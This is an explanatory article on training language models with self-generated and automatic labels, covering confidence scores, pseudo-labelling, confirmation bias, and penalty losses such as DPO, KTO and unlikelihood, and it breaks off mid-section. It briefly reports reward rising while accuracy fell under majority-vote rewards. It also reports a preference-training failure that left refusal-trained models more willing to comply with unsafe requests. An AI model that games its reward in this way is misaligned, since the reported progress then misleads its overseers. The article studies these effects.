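# Training language models on automatic confidence and undesirability signals, and the risks of self-generated labels

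## Automatic signals and the training steps that use them

In language model training, an automatic signal is a label, score or weight that comes from a model or a program instead of a person. Developers still pay people to write example answers, rank outputs and mark unwanted text, as they have long done, but expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, and once a model nears expert level in a field, even experts may have little left to teach it. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give both reasons for the growing interest in training on signals that models produce themselves: their own probabilities, agreement among their answers, a classifier's output for a text, or a second model's score. A training step uses a wrong label in the same way as a correct one, so a wrong label teaches the model the wrong thing.

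### Probabilities, loss and entropy

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.51 at $T=2$. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not the order of the tokens. To write an answer, the model draws a token, appends it and repeats, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities.

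Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out the probability is. It is zero when one token has all the probability. With natural logarithms, the three distributions above have entropies of 0.83, 0.44 and 1.02.

The standard training loss is cross-entropy, which for a single target token is $-\log p_{\text{target}}$. The loss is 0.41 if the target is the token with probability 0.67, and 2.41 if it is the token with probability 0.09. At $T=1$, the gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the target and 0 for the rest. So a training step pushes the target's logit up and all the others down, regardless of where the target came from or whether it is true.

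In self-labelling, if the target is the model's own full distribution, then $y = p$, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. But if a program treats the model's top token as certain (a hard pseudo-label), the gradient pushes the model further towards that token, even though the label adds no new information.

### Imitation, preference and reinforcement

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to lower its cross-entropy on each token of example answers, which may come from people or a model.

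Preference training uses pairs: one answer preferred, one rejected. The best-known loss is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (a fixed earlier copy), $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor the developer chooses. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, compared with their relative probabilities under the reference model.

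In reinforcement learning there is no answer to copy. The model samples several answers to a question, each of them a rollout; a person, a model or a program scores them; and the update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. Left alone, this can carry a model a long way from where it started, so developers often charge it for leaving the reference model. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a study of reinforcement learning without correct labels, write the usual objective as

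$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. The best solution has a simple form: multiply the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescale so that everything sums to one. (DPO rests on the same formula, solved for the reward.) Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.625 and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn nothing. With $\beta = 1$ the optimum gives it 0.82, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it gives 0.92. Because the reward multiplies what was already there, an answer that the reference model almost never produces stays rare unless $\beta$ is small.

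### Where the signals come from

The model's own token probabilities require the least extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. There are many ways to combine them into one confidence score, and these can rank the same responses differently. The product of the token probabilities penalises length, so a hundred tokens at 0.99 each score 0.37, while ten tokens at 0.95 each score 0.60. The average log-probability per token reverses that order. He et al. also list negative average token entropy and "self-certainty", the divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-token distribution, which is large when the model concentrates probability on a few tokens. A developer can also ask the model how sure it is and read the number in its reply, though that number is itself generated text.

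Agreement among samples takes more compute to measure, because the model has to answer the same question many times. Measuring it also requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Such a rule is easy to write for a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, but much harder for an essay or a piece of advice. He and colleagues note that there is often no sensible way to choose among such answers by vote.

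A classifier or a judge model (a language model that scores or compares outputs) can handle text of any kind. Yang and colleagues describe how FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages, was filtered. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated pages, a classifier learned to reproduce the ratings of educational value, and that classifier selected the pages other models would train on. The reported gains over unfiltered text were 12% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 24% on ARC, a set of science questions. Classifiers and judge models can also produce an undesirability mark, a signal that some text should become less likely.

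The remaining source is an external program, such as a test suite that runs the model's code, a proof checker like Lean, or a routine that checks an antiderivative numerically at a few points. These programs are useful because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. He and colleagues place most of their long-run hopes in them, since a compiler stays just as reliable as the model improves, whereas signals from the model's own probabilities or votes are limited by what the model has already learned. That seems right, but a program checks only what its author wrote down, so a test suite with a missing case will always pass code that fails only in that case. Judge models fall somewhere in between, because they make mistakes of their own, and a judge that is a copy of the model in training is likely to make the same mistakes as that model.

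### One question, eight samples

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 6 or by 8. The model answers eight times: five samples end in 28, two in 24 and one in 26. Confidence, read from agreement, is $5/8 = 0.625$. The entropy over answers is

$$-(0.625\log 0.625 + 0.25\log 0.25 + 0.125\log 0.125) \approx 0.90$$

on a scale from 0 (all eight agree) to 2.08 (all eight differ).

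A filter with a threshold of 0.6 would keep the question and store 28 as its pseudo-label, while a threshold of 0.7 would discard the question. Weighting would keep the question but multiply the loss on 28 by 0.625. A preference pair would combine one of the five solutions ending in 28, as the preferred response, with one ending in 24 or 26, as the rejected response. A majority-vote reward would give 1 to each of the five solutions and 0 to each of the other three. Algorithms that subtract the average reward of 0.625 would then give each of the five a value of 0.375, which makes them more likely, and each of the three a value of -0.625, which makes them less likely.

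The correct answer is 24. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 12 multiples of 8, but adding them counts the four multiples of 24 twice, which is presumably how the five samples got 28. The reward would therefore train the model against the two correct samples, and so would the preference pair if it happened to include one of them. Only the stricter filter does no harm, and that is luck, because it uses no more evidence that 28 is wrong than the other methods do. A three-line program looping from 1 to 100 would have found the correct answer.

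### Uncertain, wrong and undesirable

A model is uncertain when its probability is spread over many answers, but whether an answer is wrong depends on facts outside the model. Methods that train on confidence rely on uncertainty and error occurring together, which they often do, but each can occur without the other. A model asked eight times for a prime number may give eight different primes, which is maximal entropy with no errors. A model can also be confident and wrong. He and colleagues trained a small model on single mathematics problems, rewarding it only for confidence. On some problems, the highest-reward sample was wrong for nearly all of training, and the model grew steadily more confident in its wrong answer.

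Undesirability is separate from both truth and confidence because it depends on what somebody wants from the model. A private person's home address may be correct, and the model may be certain of it, but the developer may still want it gone. A villain's lie in a novel is false but welcome. So a toxicity classifier's output is not evidence that a sentence is untrue, nor is low confidence evidence that an answer is unwanted. Training code can easily blur these distinctions because every signal enters the loss as a number. A developer who pushes down every low-confidence answer is treating uncertainty as undesirable, and would have pushed down 24 in the example above.

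### Calibration and discrimination

There are two ways to measure how well a model's confidence indicates correctness, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right. It gives the other five with a confidence of 0.6, and two are right. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and this model is overconfident in both groups, by 0.1 and by 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

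$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times |0.8 - 0.9| + 0.5 \times |0.4 - 0.6| = 0.15$$

Discrimination depends only on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two answers tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24 \approx 0.71$. Random ranking would give 0.5.

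If the model reports 0.6 for every answer and gets six out of ten right, its calibration is perfect (ECE of 0), but its confidence is useless for picking out the wrong answers (AUROC of 0.5). If it instead reports 0.99 and 0.98 where it used to report 0.9 and 0.6, the ranking stays the same, so AUROC is still 0.71, but ECE rises to 0.385. Which failure matters depends on the training step. A filter that keeps the top half of answers needs only a good ranking, while multiplying the loss by the confidence also depends on the confidence values themselves.

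### Self-training since 1965, and confirmation bias

Training a machine on its own output is much older than language models. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learned to detect a fixed pattern, then replaced its teacher with its own decisions. The self-taught version no longer converged to the best possible detector, but Scudder concluded that in practice it did almost as well. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the idea to words with two meanings. For 7,538 occurrences of "plant", he used two seed words ("life" and "manufacturing") to label about 2% of the cases, trained a classifier on those, added the cases it was most confident about, and repeated the process. Across twelve such words, the best version reached 96.5% accuracy, compared with 96.1%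 for training on hand labels. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, expressed the idea as a single objective that rewards fitting the labelled examples and subtracts $\lambda$ times the model's entropy on the unlabelled ones. Self-training is the case $\lambda = 1$. Lee's pseudo-labelling (2013) used a neural network's own predictions as labels during fine-tuning, after a warm-up. In 2019 Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured what happens when those predictions are wrong.

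The earlier authors anticipated the problem. Yarowsky warned that a strong clue could become entrenched as a sign of the wrong meaning, and let examples drop back out of the training set when the classifier's confidence in them fell. Grandvalet and Bengio found that unlabelled data help mainly when the classes are well separated. They also built a case where the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, so that confident guesses would mislead. This did not harm their method, because cross-validation on the labelled examples set $\lambda$ close to zero. Many later methods lack the correct labels that provided this protection.

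Arazo and colleagues call it confirmation bias when a network fits its own incorrect pseudo-labels and becomes more confident in them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4% with 4,000 correct labels and 52.4% with only 500. A network trained on the 500 labels alone had an error rate of 43.6%, which suggests that adding pseudo-labels increased the error. The comparison is rough, though, because that network also had extra regularisation and was tested on a different set of images.

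Much of the damage comes from having so few checked labels in each batch. With 500 labelled images among 50,000 and batches of 100, a training step uses on average one label that a person has checked and 99 that the network generated. Forcing at least 16 labelled images into each batch cut the error from 52.4% to 35.1%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and the matching blend of their labels and so discourages extreme confidence, cut it to 32.1% on its own. Using both cut it to 13.7%. Self-labelling can therefore still work, at least while some of the labels are correct.

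These older results are on image classifiers, but the same pattern has appeared in language models. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Repeated training on self-made labels can do harm even without a reward. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) proves for a class of linear regressions that early rounds of refitting on such labels can remove noise, but later rounds erase the signal.

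Some reinforcement learning methods since 2025 have used self-certainty as the reward, and Arazo and colleagues had earlier used nearly the same quantity to track confirmation bias. They computed the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's output, which equals self-certainty plus a constant (the logarithm of the number of classes). They averaged it over the images the network got wrong, so a rising value meant the network was becoming more certain of its mistakes. The reward, however, covers every answer, right or wrong.

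## Training against outputs marked as undesirable

When a toxicity classifier gives a sentence a score of 0.97, or an answer checker rejects a solution, the developer has to decide how training should treat that text. The developer can leave it out, give it less weight, train on it with a warning label, or train the model to lower its probability. The choice matters most when the mark is wrong, because leaving out a good sentence removes only one example, while lowering its probability teaches the model to avoid good sentences.

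### Skipping, slowing down and tagging

Filtering drops a document whose average score $\bar R(x)$ is at or below a threshold $t$:

$$L(x) = \begin{cases} -\log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \bar R(x) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A loss of zero has a gradient of zero, so the model learns nothing at all from the document. Masking applies the same idea to single tokens and keeps them in view:

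$$L(x) = -\sum_j m_j \log \pi_\theta(x_j|x_{<j})$$

where $m_j$ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. The model still reads a masked insult as context and learns to predict the reply to it, but gets no practice in writing the insult.

Down-weighting multiplies the loss on each segment $x^i$ (a sentence or a line of code) by a factor that shrinks as the score gets worse. In reward-weighted regression the factor is exponential:

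$$L(x) = -\sum_i \exp(R(x^i)/\beta)\,\log \pi_\theta(x^i|x^{<i})$$

If $R$ is the negative of the probability that the sentence is toxic, a clean sentence has weight 1 and a certainly toxic one has weight $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is 0.14 at $\beta = 0.5$. The weight is always positive, so the model still learns to imitate the toxic sentence, only more slowly.

Tagging, or conditional training, puts a control token $c^i$ in front of each segment, one token for "good" and another for "bad", and then trains on everything:

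$$L(x) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(c^i, x^i|c^{<i}, x^{<i})$$

When the model is in use, the developer supplies the "good" token and samples what follows.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared filtering, tagging, two kinds of reward weighting and a token penalty called unlikelihood with ordinary cross-entropy in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They pretrained models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. Programs scored the text, although the title refers to human preferences. The classifier Detoxify estimated the toxicity of each sentence, Scrubadub searched for names, addresses and other personal information, and pycodestyle counted breaches of the Python style guide. The models had 124 million parameters, so the figures are dated, and the ranking of methods may not hold for larger models.

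Tagging gave the best overall balance between reducing unwanted text and preserving general ability. The average toxicity score of sampled text fell from 0.0141 under ordinary training to 0.0011, and the model predicted the last words of passages slightly more accurately than the ordinarily trained model. Filtering came close to tagging on the undesirability scores but reduced general ability the most on two of the three tasks. Reward weighting reduced unwanted text only slightly, as expected, since it still trains the model to imitate that text. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity, but the model had very low accuracy on the same last-word test, and the method hardly changed the amount of personal information or bad code style.

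Starting early also helped. The personal information score was 0.0013 with tagging throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with tagging only in the final 1.6 billion tokens, and 0.0023 with tagging only in about the final 300 million. However, the programs that marked the training text also graded the results, so this experiment cannot reveal toxicity that Detoxify misses. When a second language model wrote prompts meant to provoke bad outputs, the scores for every method were still rising after ten rounds.

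A language model can filter training data without a purpose-built classifier. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) used a model of 1.5 billion parameters to compute how likely each document made a hateful "trigger" sentence, and left the documents that made it most likely out of training. Filtering with all the trigger sentences combined lowered the maximum toxicity score from 0.93 to 0.78 and last-word accuracy only from 67.99% to 67.54%. Filtering with a list of banned words did worse on both measures, with a toxicity score of 0.88 and an accuracy of 62.19%. This suggests that much of the accuracy lost to filtering comes from crude marks that catch harmless text, though the models are again old.

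Some of the harm remains even with accurate marks, because unwanted text contains useful material. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites 2026 work by Tian and colleagues in which training directly on incorrect reasoning improved results on other kinds of problems. Tagging unwanted text keeps this useful material in the training data, while filtering removes it.

### Pushing a token down

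Unlikelihood, which Welleck and colleagues published in 2020, is the first method here that pushes. For a marked token with probability $p$, it adds the loss

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\alpha \log(1-p)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The older alternative is gradient ascent, which takes the ordinary cross-entropy loss and reverses its sign, so that training minimises $\log p$. Both lower $p$, but they push hardest in opposite circumstances.

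The softmax function gives $\partial p/\partial z = p(1-p)$ for the token's own logit $z$ and $\partial p/\partial z_j = -p\,p_j$ for the logit of any other token $j$. With $\alpha = 1$, the chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p) = p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = 1-p$$

| Probability of the marked token | Unlikelihood gradient, $p$ | Gradient-ascent gradient, $1-p$ |
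|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Unlikelihood updates shrink as the token's probability $p$ approaches zero, because the loss approaches its minimum of zero. Gradient ascent keeps pushing the token down, because $\log p$ can fall forever. At $p = 0.001$, a gradient step on the logits with step size 1 takes $p$ below 0.0004 under gradient ascent, and the next step is about as large. The same step size under unlikelihood barely changes $p$.

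Continuing to push down a token that the model has already stopped producing can harm the rest of the model. The model computes every logit from the same weights, so each further push changes weights that other words depend on. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) describes the result in unlearning, where developers try to remove private or copyrighted text from a trained model. There, gradient ascent often causes the whole model to collapse.

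At the high-probability end of the table, gradient ascent is gentler than unlikelihood. Most tokens in a bad text are ordinary words that the model rightly predicts with high confidence. If the whole text is marked as undesirable, unlikelihood pushes hardest against those words. That may be part of why it damaged last-word prediction in the toxicity experiment, although Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

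### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so lowering the marked token's probability $p$ raises the total probability of the other tokens. For another token $j$ with probability $p_j$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is $-p\,p_j/(1-p)$ under unlikelihood training and $-p_j$ under gradient ascent. With either method, a training step raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the tokens that were already most likely get the largest increases.

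In the question about numbers divisible by 6 or by 8, treating each answer as a single token, the model gave 28 a probability of 0.625, the correct answer 24 a probability of 0.25, and 26 a probability of 0.125. If an answer checker marks 28 as wrong and we apply one unlikelihood step of size 1 to the logits, the probability of 28 falls to 0.39, while 24 rises to 0.44 and 26 to 0.18. The correct answer receives 78% of the removed probability, more than the two thirds it would have received from a proportional split. It gains the most because it was already the model's second most probable answer. If 26 had been more probable than 24, most of the removed probability would have gone to another wrong answer.

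Now suppose a majority vote marks 24 as undesirable instead. The same step lowers 24 to 0.18 and raises 28 from 0.625 to 0.70. The probability of 26 also falls slightly, from 0.125 to 0.119, because its logit rises by less than the average. Penalising a correct minority answer therefore concentrates probability on the model's most likely wrong answer, even though that answer was never rewarded.

### The argument for a tiny penalty weight

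*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses unlikelihood with a weight of $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ and offers a proof that a weight near 1 would be dangerous. The method fine-tunes models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 50,000 correct solutions to which the model assigns low probability. A fuller version also penalises 50,000 wrong solutions to which the model assigns high probability.

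The gradients do not explode at the logits, although Mu and colleagues conclude that they explode and overwrite what the model has learned. The proof starts from the gradient on the other logits, $-p_j\,p/(1-p)$. The factor $p/(1-p)$ is 99 at $p = 0.99$ and goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1. But it multiplies $p_j$, and at $p = 0.99$ all the other tokens together have a probability of only 0.01. Their gradients therefore add up in magnitude to $99 \times 0.01 = 0.99$, and in general to exactly $p$. No logit receives a gradient larger than 1 in magnitude, just as under cross-entropy.

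If a token with probability 0.99 appears in a correct solution, cross-entropy pushes its logit up by 0.01. If the same token appears in a wrong solution, unlikelihood pushes it down by 0.99, which is 99 times as hard. Mu and colleagues choose wrong solutions that the model finds likely, so the model will give most of their tokens high probability, and many of those tokens will be valid algebra or plain English. A small $\alpha$ is a reasonable way to protect them. A weight of $10^{-4}$ makes the two pushes equal at $p = 0.9999$.

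The paper's test of different penalty weights fits neither account very neatly. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 35.4% of problems at the first attempt with $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, 26.7% with $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and 30.2% with $5 \times 10^{-4}$. The smallest weight did best, but accuracy did not fall steadily as the weight increased. The model scored 35.0% without any penalty, so the best penalty was about as good as none. Across six benchmarks, the penalty left the model slightly worse at the first attempt (25.6% against 26.2%) but slightly better after further reinforcement learning (29.0% against 28.4%). Most of the method's benefit came from training on the correct solutions.

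### Lowering an answer against a reference

The next two losses apply to whole answers and measure change from a reference model, which restrains training in a way that plain gradient ascent does not. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ with margin $m = \beta(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios $\log[\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ of the preferred and rejected answers.

A training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected answer $y_l$, with both gradients weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. For the tokens of the rejected answer, this is gradient ascent, including the factor $1-p$, multiplied by a number that shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. Training starts from the reference model, so initially $m = 0$ and $\sigma(-m) = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\sigma(-m)$ drops to 0.12 when the log-ratio of the preferred answer exceeds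 that of the rejected answer by 20, and to 0.007 when the difference is 50. For a pair that the model ranks badly wrong, $\sigma(-m)$ approaches 1.

DPO needs a preferred answer to the same prompt, and a classifier that only marks outputs as bad does not supply one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that takes one answer at a time with a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable". With $r$ as the answer's log-ratio, the loss is

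$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved overall from the reference model. The program estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch and averaging the log-ratios, replacing a negative average with zero. An undesirable answer therefore has to become less likely relative to the model's overall movement. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let the developer compensate for a large imbalance between the numbers of desirable and undesirable marks.

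The loss pushes down an undesirable answer with strength $\lambda_U\beta\,s(1-s)$, where $s = \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$. The push is strongest when $r$ equals the reference point $z_0$. It fades to almost nothing when $r$ is far below $z_0$, as in DPO, but it also fades when $r$ is far above $z_0$, where DPO pushes hardest.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two losses on Pythia and Llama models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, now several generations old. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against those that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed about equally. Without that stage, KTO did better on the Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. In a separate test using UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-scored answers, KTO reached 53.5% on grade-school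 mathematics problems and DPO 40.0%. KTO still reached 50.0% with only one answer from each pair, which halved its data. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, KTO scored 52.6% and DPO 44.1%, but the two were nearly equal on MMLU, at 58.6% and 58.2%.

So training doesn't require pairs of outputs. This makes automatic marks easier to use, because a classifier can mark millions of single outputs. Some of the evidence depends on one judge model's ratings, but the answers to the mathematics problems can be checked.

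Unlearning shows that a reference model does not make a penalty safe. Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the rejected half of DPO:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

Zhou and colleagues applied this kind of training to TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and the model's score on everything it was supposed to keep fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They suspected that the penalty covered too many words, so they had GPT-4 pick out the unwanted ones and penalised only those. The score still fell by 74%. The loss also rose on the unmarked words in the same sentences, although the objective did not penalise them. Adding ordinary cross-entropy on those words slowed the decline considerably. Marking the unwanted words precisely was evidently not enough, because penalising them also affected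 other words through the shared weights.

### When the preferred answer falls too

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer by 25 and that of the preferred answer by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the preferred answer has become about 150 times less likely.

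*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and its theory and experiments tie the effect to pairs whose two answers are similar. For example, a preferred answer of "I can't help with that" and a rejected answer of "I won't help with that" share most of their words and much of the model's internal representation. Roughly speaking, this overlap means that making the rejected answer less likely also makes the preferred one less likely, and the lost probability must go to other answers. In the worst cases it went to answers with the opposite meaning, and models that were being trained to refuse unsafe requests became more willing to comply. The paper scores each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are, and leaving out the pairs with the highest scores prevented the failure.

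That advice conflicts with the finding in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) that models learn much more from near-miss errors than from random wrong answers. The most informative pairs may therefore also be the most likely to cause displacement, and a developer who filters them out to reduce that risk also loses some of the learning signal.

Another remedy is to change the loss. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference model and add up three terms. Two of them are

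$$L_w = -\lambda_w\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x), \qquad L_l = \lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in y_l}\left[\text{softplus}(-\log\pi_\theta(t|x)-\delta)^{q}\right]$$

where $\text{softplus}(u) = \log(1+e^u)$. The first is ordinary imitation of the preferred answer, which stops it from sinking. The second is unusual, because it penalises tokens of the *rejected* answer for becoming too rare. With the published settings ($\delta = 1.25$, $q = 2.5$) it is about 190 times larger for a token at 0.001 than for one at 0.29. The third term does the separating:

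$$L_{\text{dist}} = \lambda_d\,\max(0, m_h-\Delta)\,\sigma(-\kappa(\Delta-m_s))$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. Once $\Delta$ reaches the margin $m_h = 1.5$, this term is zero and no term pushes the rejected answer down. The first term still raises the preferred answer, and the second still protects rare tokens in the rejected one.

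Afanasyev and Iov trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades conversations, Gemma3-4B scored 6.15 with SLIME and 5.15 with DPO, and the other two models also did better with SLIME. The results were less clear on the harder Arena-Hard test, where DPO scored higher on Llama3.2-3B (11.1 against 9.7) and the two methods were nearly level on Qwen3-4B. Removing the imitation term lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing the floor under rejected tokens lowered it to 5.74.

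These results support the diagnosis only indirectly, because they are benchmark scores rather than measurements of how likely the preferred answers became. The advantage also varied with the exponent $q$. Gemma's score was lower with $q$ at 2 (5.76) or 3 (5.66) than at 2.5, so either the method is sensitive to $q$ or the differences between runs are large. Still, keeping some plain imitation of the preferred answer takes little extra compute and directly addresses the fault.

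### Negative reward

In reinforcement learning the model generates the bad answers itself. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the usual objective into two parts, one that raises the probability of correct answers and one that lowers the probability of wrong ones. The second part is

$$L_{\text{neg}} = \sum_{y:\,r(x,y)=-1}\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

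For a single token, the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at $p = 0.9$, 0.09 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.001$. It is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so ordinary words that the model is confident about are fairly safe, and training barely changes tokens that are already very unlikely. Standard algorithms produce the same average update through sampling. When they penalise a freshly sampled token, the update is proportional to $1-p$, as in gradient ascent, but the model samples that token only with probability $p$. This factor of $p$ depends on fresh sampling, so a developer who repeatedly trains on stored wrong answers loses its protection.

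Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, sampling eight solutions to each and checking the final answers against the known ones. In some runs the model learned only from the correct solutions, and in others only from the wrong ones. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A high pass@256 means the model can still solve problems in a variety of ways.

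| Training signal | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with PPO (a standard algorithm) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct ones at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

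The model that was never rewarded for correct solutions gained 12.5 points on MATH at the first attempt and lost no variety. The model trained only on correct solutions gained nearly as much but fell below the base model at 256 attempts. This sharpening is expected when training keeps making the same answers more likely. The AIME differences are less reliable than they appear, because the contest has 30 problems and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is only two of them. On Qwen3-4B, training on correct solutions alone did not help, while training on wrong ones alone raised the MATH score to 94.0%.

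Penalties work here because the probability removed from a penalized answer moves to the model's other candidate answers, and these models had good candidates. Zhu and colleagues recommend the one-tenth weighting for models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen family. The marks were also correct, since a program compared each answer with the known solution.

### Wrong marks

When undesirable text is rare, even a good classifier's marks are mostly wrong. Suppose 1% of sentences are toxic, and the classifier marks 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Of every 10,000 sentences, it marks 90 toxic ones and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of the marked sentences are harmless. Filtering out all the marked sentences would remove less than 6% of the data, but unlikelihood training on the same marks would mostly suppress harmless sentences.

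In a preference pair, a wrong mark swaps the preferred and rejected answers. Plain DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, and if the model is fairly accurate, many of those pairs will be mislabelled. KTO learns almost nothing from such cases because its gradient shrinks when an answer is far on the wrong side of the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage with noisy data, but add that KTO will also fail to learn from correct examples that are hard to learn.

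They also prove that DPO can prefer an answer that only a minority of the marks favour. If a majority share $P$ of the marks favours answer $a$ and the rest favour $b$, the best DPO solution still gives $b$ more probability whenever the reference model favoured $b$ by a factor of more than $(P/(1-P))^{1/\beta}$. With 20% of marks flipped and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million. Whole answers can easily differ by this much, since twenty tokens that are each twice as likely produce that ratio.

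There are two common repairs to the loss itself. Label smoothing treats every mark as if it had a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,[-\log\sigma(m)] + \varepsilon\,[-\log\sigma(-m)]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the gradient with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - 0.8$. It reaches zero at $m = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, so no pair pushes the margin up indefinitely. But smoothing does not correct the flipped marks. When the gradient is averaged over many similar pairs with 20% of their marks flipped, plain DPO already settles at a margin of 1.39, and adding smoothing lowers it to 0.75.

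Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a correction in 2024 that subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{corr}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,[-\log\sigma(m)] - \varepsilon\,[-\log\sigma(-m)]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

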